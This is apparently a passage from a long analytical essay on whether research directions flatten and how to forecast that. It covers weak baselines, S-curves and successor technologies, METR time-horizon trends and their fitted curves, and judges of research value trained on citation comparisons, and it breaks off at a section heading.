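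This happened in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that match a query. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reviewed papers published between 1998 and 2008 that used the same standard test collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, but the review found little evidence that the technology had improved over the decade. The baselines often scored below the median of the systems that had originally competed on those collections, and only a handful of experiments beat the best original automatic system. Lin (2018) wrote that comparisons with hand-picked baselines were still common.

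Weak baselines can cause a plateau as well as hide one. When researchers start from a mediocre system instead of the best one, their improvements may never accumulate. The flat record is therefore weak evidence that retrieval research had run out of ideas. A learned judge trained on the gains these papers reported would wrongly rate the direction as productive throughout the decade.

Deep metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, had the same problem. Papers often claimed to more than double the performance of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, using the same network and equally careful tuning for each. It measured how often the image closest to a given one showed the same kind of object.

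| Image collection | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best later method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The later methods' real gains on cars and products were only three to four points after more than a decade. Musgrave and colleagues found several reasons the published gains were much larger. Many papers copied poor results for the old methods instead of testing those methods properly, and some of these results seem to come from a faulty 2016 implementation. One widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors. That network scored 48.7% on birds before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the competitors' network. Most papers also chose their settings using the test results.

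The retest may slightly understate progress, because a method can depend on conditions that the common setup excludes. One newer method did much better when trained on larger batches of images, though even then it only matched the others.

Gideoni and colleagues found similar problems in current work on AI agents. They examined systems that automatically design scaffolds, which are arrangements of several language-model calls that solve a problem together. On problems from a mathematics contest, the selected scaffolds did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among several answers. The systems had tested each candidate only a few times, so they often picked candidates that had scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the selected scaffolds ten times instead of three, their scores fell, and the elaborate search system no longer differed clearly from independent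 draws.

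## When a new approach lifts progress after the old one flattens

A research direction can run out of large gains while its field keeps improving. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, systems with hand-designed features stopped improving, but AlexNet cut the record error sharply. Progress that year flattened if hand-designed features count as their own direction, but sped up if the direction is image recognition as a whole.

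### How several S-curves add up

Suppose each approach adds 100 points to a record along a logistic curve, taking eight years to go from 2 points to 98. A new approach starts at regular intervals, and its points add to those from earlier approaches. The table shows how fast the record rises, in points per year, once several approaches have started.

| Years between approaches | Fastest progress | Slowest progress | Average |
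|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 22 | 25 |
| 6 | 25 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.3 | 10 |

When a new approach arrives every four years, the record rises in almost a straight line, even though each approach flattens. If the gap is ten years, the record rises in steps and nearly stops between them. Exponential growth, like that of computer chips, requires more of each new approach, which has to multiply the level by the same factor every time.

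Speed records are a popular example of such a sequence, with jets taking over from propellers, but they grew very unevenly. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, covers 1903 to 1976 and finds that average growth rose from 16 to 129 mph a year with the flight of the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. That flight added about 300 mph to the record, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The Fairey Delta 2 was a jet, but jets had held the official record since 1945, so the speed-up came a decade after the change of engine, and drawing one S-curve per engine type would not have predicted that timing.

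The land speed record fits the idea better. AI Impacts (2019) found that the record had recently been growing by 1.8 mph a year, and that this rose to 164 mph a year shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle appeared. Both comparisons are per year, so more money and more attempts may explain part of either speed-up.

### The argument that something else will take over

People who expect a field to keep advancing often rely on successors. Their argument has four premises:

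1. Each approach eventually flattens.
2. Some other approach can go further on the same measure.
3. Someone develops that approach by the time the old one flattens.
4. People move to it, even if it starts out worse.

If all four conditions hold, the record keeps rising. It keeps its old pace only if the new approach also adds enough to make up for any wait, as the table shows.

The third premise has the least support. Lists of past successions do little to establish it, because people compile them from fields where a successor did arrive. The air-speed record for jets has stood since 1976. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but it belongs to a different class because another aircraft carried it into the air. Whether a successor was available therefore depends on how broadly the record is defined. Few people have tried to beat the 1976 record, so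 the plateau may reflect a lack of interest in faster jets more than a limit of the technology.

### Foster's advice and the disk drive industry

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the technology S-curve among managers in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. His horizontal axis was the effort firms put into a technology. He advised firms to watch for shrinking returns and move to the next technology in time. The attackers in the subtitle are newcomers, who have nothing invested in the old technology and can gain an advantage by moving first.

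To follow this advice, a firm has to know roughly where the limit is. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, Christensen (1992) accepted that the S-curve usefully describes how a whole industry replaces old technologies. He used the history of disk drives to examine whether it also helps the managers of a single firm. He treated a drive's components separately from its architecture, the way the components fit together.

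Disk drive makers switched from ferrite to thin-film heads for reading and writing data at very different points. Some that stayed with ferrite reached much higher recording densities with it than others had when they abandoned it. The density that a firm's engineers took to be ferrite's limit therefore depended partly on how far they had developed it.

It is also doubtful that moving to new components helped drive makers. It made no significant difference to their chances of survival, while firms that entered with proven components in products for new markets did significantly better. Survival is a crude measure, since a better head could raise a firm's profits without determining whether it survived. Still, the result gives little support for switching early as a general rule.

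In the companion paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms when the architecture changed, but not when only a component did. The successive sizes of disk drive help explain why. According to Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* (2014), mainframe makers used 14-inch drives and had no interest in the first 8-inch ones, which stored less. Makers of minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes, bought them instead. The 8-inch drives improved every year and eventually gained a share of the mainframe market, and 5.25-inch drives followed a similar course.

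The second premise of the argument requires a successor that is better on the same measure, but for years the 8-inch drive was worse on the measure that mainframe makers cared about. A record curve leaves out such a successor until it overtakes the old technology. Suppose the old technology scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while the new one scores 20 and improves by 40% a year. For five years the record rises by 5 points a year. In the sixth year the new technology takes the lead and the record rises by 26 points, then by 60 in the seventh. A learned judge given only the record would have no evidence that this jump was coming, even though the new technology's own scores were growing quickly all along.

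In *Choosing Technology*, Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) point out a puzzle in this view. If a technology's nature fixes its potential, it is unclear why a firm's strategy should matter, but if firms' choices shape the technology, it is unclear why so many technologies follow an S-curve. Part of the answer may be that progress can flatten even without a fixed potential. New records come more slowly over time even when attempts differ only by luck, so two technologies can have similar curves for different reasons.

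### Technologies that recover without a successor

The first premise can fail because an old technology can start improving again. Sood and Tellis, two marketing researchers, describe technological improvement as many periods of no progress followed by large spurts. In electric lighting, one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years after they entered the market. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. A firm that had dropped gas discharge because it seemed to have reached its limit would have abandoned the technology that later regained the lead.

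Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. A technology's performance stays level for a while, then jumps, and the model estimates the size of the jumps and the time between them. They found that technologies with long average waits continue to take large steps. On an S-curve, by contrast, a long flat stretch after a period of growth means that only small gains remain.

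The difference matters when judging progress from a few years of data. A technology that jumps 20 points every ten years and one that gains 2 points every year improve equally fast in the long run, but over a randomly chosen five years, the first has a 50% chance of showing no progress.

Sood and colleagues' other findings are harder to turn into advice. Technologies that had already taken several steps tended to take smaller steps after shorter waits, so their overall pace could be faster or slower. With more competitors, steps were smaller and waits were longer, so progress was slower. Competitors may have divided the total effort instead of adding to it.

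These findings also depend on how broadly a technology is defined. Gas discharge is a broad category. Under a narrower definition, the improvement that revived it might count as a new technology, which replaced the old one after it reached its limit.

### Whether breakthroughs use up the ideas for the next one

A new approach is more likely to be ready when the old one flattens if some researchers are still working on alternatives. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that when a breakthrough draws a whole field to one approach, the field loses some of the variety from which the next breakthrough would have come.

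One study analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how concentrated attention was by taking the ten most distinctive keywords of each abstract and calculating a Gini coefficient for each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when the Transformer appeared. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

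They also report that 54% of the 918,862 moves between subfields ended in AI. This figure is less striking than it looks, because a figure close to 50% could arise with no net movement. An author who has moved into AI must leave it before moving in again, so each author's moves in and out can differ by at most one. Still, at most 46% of the moves were out of AI, so the net inflow was at least 8% of all moves.

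The claim that ideas run out rests on a different count. Lu and colleagues treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It dies after three years in a row without meeting this standard, and the ideas in use are all those that have ever met it minus the dead ones. Lu and colleagues fitted this curve to the yearly totals:

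ideas in use = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the level left over from the previous cycle, K is the most that the new cycle can add, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. From a later year s onwards, a factor of e^(−d(t − s)) multiplies the result and produces a decaying tail. If d is 0.05, the count is 5% below the logistic curve one year after s and 22% below it after five.

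Lu and colleagues fitted the six quantities separately for the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017. The limit rose after each breakthrough, but the count then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models arrived, the count has started to bend downwards before reaching the new limit. Lu and colleagues consider the period after 2022 too short for a firm conclusion.

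The earlier cycles are short too. The middle one has six yearly totals, and a curve with six adjustable parameters can fit six points closely whether or not ideas follow it. The last one has eight at most. Its totals for the final years may also be too low, which could explain some of the latest downturn. The data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025, when nobody could know which 2025 ideas would last into 2026, and any 2025 papers missing from the database would reduce the count for 2024.

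Growth in the number of papers, rather than breakthroughs, might explain the rising limit, because the threshold stays fixed at ten papers. A noun that appears in one of every 20,000 papers would appear in about five papers in a year with 100,000, which is below the threshold, and in about 20 in a year with 400,000, which is above it. Lu and colleagues got similar results with a second noun-finding program and with noun phrases in place of single nouns, but neither check corrects for the growing number of papers.

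Even an accurate count of nouns would not measure progress. A general method can make many specialised ones unnecessary, so their names disappear from abstracts while results improve. The downturn in ideas also came while Epoch AI's capability index was rising faster than before. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in structural biology, where new nouns surged with cryo-electron microscopy, which images molecules in fine detail. They rose again, but much less, with AlphaFold, an AI system that supplies reliable structures for nearly any protein. Experts in the field attribute the difference to how widely each method was adopted. The count thus seems to track how many researchers changed their work rather than how much the field gained.

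The weaker second surge in structural biology also fits poorly with the claim that bigger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster. In computer science, that claim is based on two or three breakthroughs. There is better evidence that attention narrows, because that finding doesn't depend on a fitted curve and holds with five, ten or fifteen keywords per paper. The narrowing is a reason to worry about the third premise, but it doesn't show that a successor will be late. A concentrated field might also develop its current approach faster and leave more resources for the search for a new one.

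### Where one direction ends and the next begins

Lu and colleagues' category of AI includes fuzzy logic, QR codes and currency recognition, so it is much broader than the approach they believe is crowding out others. A different boundary could produce a different curve. For example, the land speed record contains no jump worth more than ten years of progress when measured against a single straight trend. When AI Impacts treated the same records as several trends, it found four such jumps, worth 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

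Anyone who can define a research direction as narrowly or broadly as they like can choose a definition under which progress flattens or one under which it continues. Progress from tuning one network's learning rate flattens within days, while progress in teaching computers to recognise images may never flatten, because any method that succeeds counts as part of that direction. It can then be true by definition both that every direction flattens and that progress always continues, and neither claim helps anyone decide what to work on.

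The boundary of a research direction is especially easy to move after the results are in. Suppose twenty teams work on variants of one method. Nineteen fail, and the twentieth does so well that people give its variant a new name. The old direction is left with nineteen failures and looks exhausted, though anyone who had funded it would have funded the success too. A useful definition therefore has to state in advance what stays fixed within the direction. "Image classifiers with hand-designed features" does this. AlexNet learned its features, so it falls outside the definition whatever its score.

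The work within a direction should also be similar enough that past gains help predict the next one. If forecasts tested on old records improve when two neighbouring directions share one curve, the boundary between them is probably unnecessary, and a direction is probably too broad if splitting it improves the forecasts. Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves was in effect such a test, and its results mostly support treating reasoning models as a separate direction.

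Narrow directions soon have too little data for such a test. The wait between records can be long by luck, so a direction with ten attempts can look flat even when progress hasn't slowed. The definition of a direction has to include enough attempts to rule this out, both failed and successful, with a measure of the effort behind them.

Finally, the unit has to be something people can choose to work on or leave. A doctoral student choosing between two ways of training the same network needs a smaller unit than a government choosing between AI and materials science. One experiment can belong to both a narrow direction that has flattened and a broader one that is still climbing, so a judge rating "the direction" needs to be told which one the decision is about.

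## Whether the flattening can be predicted before it happens

Even when people agree on a research direction and how to measure it, they need to know the limit to work out where the direction is on the curve. While scores are still rising steeply, they contain very little information about that limit.

### What early scores leave open

Suppose two research directions follow the logistic equation exactly. Both start at a score of 1 with a growth rate of k = 1, but one has a limit of 100 and the other a limit of 200.

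| Time | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 3% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 43.1 | 21% |
| 5 | 60 | 85 | 42% |
| 8 | 97 | 187 | 94% |

Suppose each measured score has a random error of about 10%, and someone who knows everything except the limit has to tell which of the two curves the scores come from. With one measurement at each whole time step up to 3, their best guess is right 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adding a measurement at time 4 raises this to 85%, and another at time 5 raises it to 98%. By time 5, the first direction has already passed its inflection point, at time 4.6.

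Forecasters usually have to estimate the growth rate as well. If the second direction grows at a rate of 0.97 instead of 1, its scores stay within 3% of the first direction's up to time 3, and the best guess is right only 57% of the time. The second direction still reaches 184 by time 8.

Sandberg and colleagues explain the problem with a more general equation:

y' = k × H(y) × y

The damping function H equals 1 when the score is near zero and falls to 0 at the limit. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L, where y is the score and L is the limit, so H starts falling as soon as the score rises. Early scores therefore depend slightly on the limit, and three perfectly accurate scores would be enough to calculate it.

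The trace disappears if the damping starts later. One of Sandberg and colleagues' examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here H stays at 1 until the score reaches half the limit, so growth is exactly exponential up to that point. Then H starts to fall and growth immediately slows. With limits of 100 and 200, both curves are at 20 at time 3 and at 50 at time 3.9, but at time 5 they are at 90 and 138. Scores below 50 could not distinguish the two curves, however many there were and however accurate. A learned judge given only those scores couldn't either, no matter how large it was or how much data from other directions it had trained on. It would need other information about the direction that indicated the limit.

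Damping can start late for ordinary reasons. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population made up of a small group and a large one, with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. Case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so the early numbers were little help in predicting how the disease would spread in the large group. A research direction could behave similarly if its early gains all came from one kind of problem and its limit depended on another.

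### Why fitted curves tend to bend at the present

A logistic curve fitted to early data tends to place the inflection point too close to the date of the forecast. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point moved later with each forecast until the real one was reached.

Early estimates of the limit also tend towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve this is the same error, because the inflection point is at half the limit. At time 3 in the table, doubling the current score would give limits of about 34 and 37, but the true limits are 100 and 200. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound if the damping strengthens as the curve rises, and as an upper bound if the damping is strong from the start. The scores don't show how the damping works, so a forecaster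 can't tell from them alone whether an estimate is too low or too high.

Several forecasts of when growth would flatten have failed. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast 14 million COVID-19 infections in total, and a year later the number of cases was already at least ten times as high. These examples show that a plausible mechanism, such as a finite amount of oil, is not enough to predict when a curve will flatten. They don't show how often such forecasts fail, because they were chosen as examples of failure.

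S-curves have a better reputation than this record suggests, partly because they fit completed histories so well. Those fits use data from after the bend, which a forecaster trying to predict it doesn't have.

### An S-curve for time horizons

METR had reported that its time horizons were growing exponentially, and that an S-curve fitted to them had its inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted S-curves to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

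Their dataset was a little longer than METR's, but the type of curve was the same. We would expect such different answers if the data barely determine the inflection point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new results, gives this as a reason for not using a logistic curve, explaining that small differences in the early data can lead to very different limits.

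Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point. The fitting method also gave most of the weight to recent models, because it minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. A 20% error on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 20% error on a two-minute one.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two abilities:

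horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term is what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Suppose base ability has levelled off at 10 minutes while reasoning multiplies it by 2, 4, 8, 12, 14 and 15 in successive periods. The horizon doubles from 20 to 40 to 80 minutes, then grows more slowly to 120, 140 and 150. Someone who saw only the first three periods would take the growth for exponential.

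In the fitted model, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Growth would then level off unless a new breakthrough sustained it. This is the familiar argument about successive approaches, except that the model multiplies their contributions instead of adding them.

Ge and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their model, a plain product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points, rises rapidly until the last inflection point and then levels off. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, because each S-curve's rate falls as it matures. METR's horizons grew faster after 2024, so the simplified version doesn't describe them well. The fitted model's growth rate, by contrast, can rise because reasoning adds to a multiplier that starts at 1.

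The errors they report favour the S-curves, but each model was trying to minimise something different:

| Model | What the fit used | Mean squared error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Successes on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Successes on tasks | 512 |
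| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Successes on tasks | 2,875 |

Only the single S-curve was fitted by directly minimising the error in the last column, so its low figure is expected. It also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that multiplying abilities is an assumption that needs more work. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. In their abstract, however, they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

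### What METR measured next

The single S-curve implies a fairly low limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was released seven weeks before the supposed inflection point. If the curve was near that level at its halfway point, its limit was somewhere near four hours.

METR's estimates soon passed that. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, those for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

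| Model | Date METR added it | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

METR published the first of these results seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper, which did not include it. For the other two models, even the lower end of the interval is above four hours.

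The intervals are wide because the suite had few tasks of this length, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The range from 8.5 to 55 hours spans about 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. A slowdown lasting a few months could therefore easily have gone unnoticed.

Known biases mostly make the recent estimates too high. METR found that about 80% of its staff's estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too long, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Reasonable alternatives to METR's formula lower them by up to 35%. If the 30% and 35% reductions both applied in full, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 5.5 hours,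 still above the S-curve's limit.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results treating the human completion times as uncertain. A consistent error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and METR's public data are not enough to check whether it did.

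METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These results also count against Ge and colleagues' second model, which stayed close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and then began to level off. However, the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so they may have the same upward bias as the old ones.

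Even a forecast based on exponential growth turned out too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above roughly 40. She started from the old doubling time and raised the estimate to account for signs of faster growth. By early March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The old trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Mythos Preview was already at 16 or more when METR tested it in March.

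The continued growth may not extend to all kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend holds for tasks with automatically checkable results, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This result comes from a single date, so it doesn't show whether progress on judgement is slow or only started later.

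Some evidence suggests slower growth in everyday research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the task length that models complete 80% of the time, called their time horizon. It compares horizons in internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from Epoch's capability index. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. However, the inferred horizons are not METR measurements, and the growth comparison covers only four months.

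### Expecting a trend to last as long again

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses Ge and colleagues' S-curve as his main example of people wrongly concluding that growth has started to slow. He also cites official forecasts that solar power was about to level off, which were wrong year after year. The fact that growth must end eventually is no reason to expect it to end now.

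Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. When nobody understands the trend, he recommends Lindy's Law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 it had lasted seven years. The law then predicts another seven years, with a 22% chance that the era ends within two.

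The 22% follows if the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if at least seven-ninths of its life is already over, and the chance of that is two-ninths. In general, the chance that a trend of age a ends within x more years is

x / (a + x)

This depends on several choices, and changing one at a time gives very different answers.

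| How the rule is applied | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|
| Seven years so far, median remaining time seven years | 22% |
| Seven years so far, mean remaining time seven years | 40% |
| Trend dated from the first reasoning model, in September 2024 | 55% |
| Duration measured in total compute, which grows fourfold a year | 94% |

The second row is included because "on average" could refer to the median or the mean. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond time t is proportional to t^(−α), and admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. With α = 1, the median remaining time equals the trend's age, but the mean is infinite. With α = 2, the mean remaining time equals the age, and the chance of an end within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

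The third row follows Alexander's own wording. He counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves suggests that reasoning models changed it in 2024. By that count, the trend was only 20 months old when he wrote. A change of shape could also be an acceleration, so a short expected wait for the next change would not necessarily mean that progress was about to flatten.

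The last row assumes that the trend depends on compute rather than calendar time. If annual compute grows fourfold a year, the total used so far doubles about every six months. Under Lindy's Law, the trend's median remaining life would then be only about six months, the time needed to use as much compute again. Lindy's Law gives no reason to prefer years to compute. Choosing between them requires knowing what drives the trend, and the prediction depends heavily on that choice.

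The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last once it has become striking, and they rarely ask about one that died after a few months. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a similar principle proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. They accept that it can help estimate the date of an inflection point when the starting date is known, but they advise caution and cite its critics. They also point out that it doesn't work for estimating the height of an S-curve. A logistic curve spends most of its time close to zero or close to its limit, so it is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment.

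Alexander's objection to forecasts of an immediate plateau holds despite these problems, because it doesn't depend on the 22% figure. Anyone who expects the curve to flatten soon should be able to say what will flatten it. The same applies to anyone who predicts that it will keep rising until a particular date.

### Knowing the ceiling

Forecasts improve greatly when the forecaster knows the limit from a source other than the curve. Suppose the forecaster in the example at the start of this section knows that the limit is 100. They can convert each score to log-odds, draw a straight line through the points and find the inflection point where the line crosses zero. With a 10% error in each score, the four measurements from time 0 to time 3 would be enough to estimate the time of the inflection point to within about 0.2 time units. Without knowing the limit, the forecaster could hardly use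 the same measurements to distinguish an inflection point at 4.6 from one at 5.3.

The flattening of a benchmark score is often predictable because test-makers can estimate the benchmark's ceiling by checking the answer key. Time horizons have no known ceiling. Knowing a benchmark's ceiling is less useful for judging a research direction, whose own limit may be far below that ceiling or, if the test is easy, far above it.

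Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from epidemic forecasting that predictions become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its limit. They trust the rule only when independent evidence establishes the limit. Otherwise, the forecaster has to estimate the limit from the curve to tell whether the curve is far enough along to give a reliable estimate.

### Knowing the mechanism

Knowing how a process works can provide information about its limit that early scores lack. Sandberg and colleagues illustrated this by taking five noisy measurements from a logistic curve before its inflection point and estimating the limit, whose true value was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker support than it seems because their method began by treating all limits from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so its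 average estimate before seeing any data already equaled the true value.

Forecasts of inputs are more useful. A developer's spending plans can show that compute growth will slow from a certain year, as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons, even if the record of progress still looks exponential. The size of the slowdown in progress then depends on how sensitive progress is to compute, which researchers can study separately.

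Investigators can also look for the damping directly. In November 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

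A lack of visible diminishing returns is also only limited evidence that progress will continue. In the example where damping begins at half the limit, diminishing returns don't appear before that point. It would be more informative to identify what could run out, such as chips, data or problems with checkable answers, and estimate how much is left.

People may also change the curve by acting on a forecast. Sandberg and colleagues mention epidemics, where a gloomy forecast can lead to measures that prevent it from coming true. In research, a forecast could instead bring about the flattening it predicts. If funders withdraw because they expect a direction to flatten soon, the record will stop rising, and the forecast will look correct even if large gains were still possible.

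### Waiting for data from beyond the bend

As a logistic curve passes its inflection point, new scores become more useful for estimating the limit and less useful for estimating the growth rate. Khatri and colleagues had this advantage in their successful forecasts of reinforcement-learning runs because they fitted their curves to runs that were already slowing down.

Even at the inflection point, forecasters can't tell where a curve will level off unless they know its shape. Sandberg and colleagues plot a family of curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5 but have different damping afterwards. Their limits range from 0.67 to 1, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.5. Only scores from the slowing part of the curve can narrow that range, and effort must have been steady or measured during that period, since a loss of interest would produce the same bend.

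This evidence comes late but can still be useful. In the example with limits of 100 and 200, a forecaster at time 5 can tell the curves apart with 98% confidence, when the first direction still has 40 of its 100 points left to gain and the second has 115 of its 200.

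## What existing judges of research value are trained to predict

A judge can learn only what its training labels contain. One way to check whether the labels reflect a direction's position on the progress curve is to imagine the same papers in a direction whose gains have shrunk. If the correct answers would stay the same, the judge cannot learn that position from them.

### Citations

Tong and colleagues trained their judge to predict which of two papers has more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and year. On 1,000 new pairs, the best version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the same language model before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which had no special training. An answer counts as right only if the judge picks the more-cited paper whichever one is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%. The pairs are clear cases, in which one paper has at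 least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

The judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training period, so what it had learned still held a year later. The citation counts for this test date from July 2026, so they cover at most about a year and a half after publication.

Matching by field and year makes the comparison fair, because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. It also removes any rise or fall that the whole field shares. If a paper's citations equal F × q, where F depends on the field and year and q depends on the paper, then the ratio of citations for two papers from the same field and year is q₁/q₂, whatever F is. If interest in the field halves, papers that would have had 100 and 40 citations get 50 and 20, so the correct answer stays the same.

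Differences between topics within a field can remain. If one topic is attracting researchers and another is losing them, papers on the first will tend to win, and the judge can learn this. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the two papers came out a week apart, one proposing an algorithm for training language models and the other a way to generate training data. The judge correctly chose the first, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay relevant while data pipelines change often, so it was judging the two directions as well as the two papers.

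Tong and colleagues built a test of 245 pairs of papers with closely related titles and abstracts to check that the judge had learned more than which topics are popular. They also built a test of 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist. Training raised the accuracy of two models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. The smaller gains suggest that topics and authors explain part of the judge's advantage, though the tests also differ in other ways.

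The topic-matched result is good evidence that the judge can distinguish a stronger paper from a weaker one. But two papers on the same topic in the same year are at about the same position on the curve, so the result doesn't test whether the judge can identify that position.

Total citation counts also omit timing. A paper cited 10, 20, 30 and 40 times in successive years has the same total as one cited 40, 30, 20 and 10 times, although attention is growing for the first and fading for the second. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations change over time, mainly to identify papers whose influence comes late. Yearly counts could also help a judge recognise a topic that is losing attention.

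The same problem arises when the judge is used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used a judge to train a model to propose follow-ups to a given paper. The model proposes eight ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The eight rewards always average one half, whether the original paper opened a productive direction or came at the end of an exhausted one. This reward trains the model to find the best follow-up, but not to recognize when a direction isn't worth following up.

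### Which of two ideas scores higher

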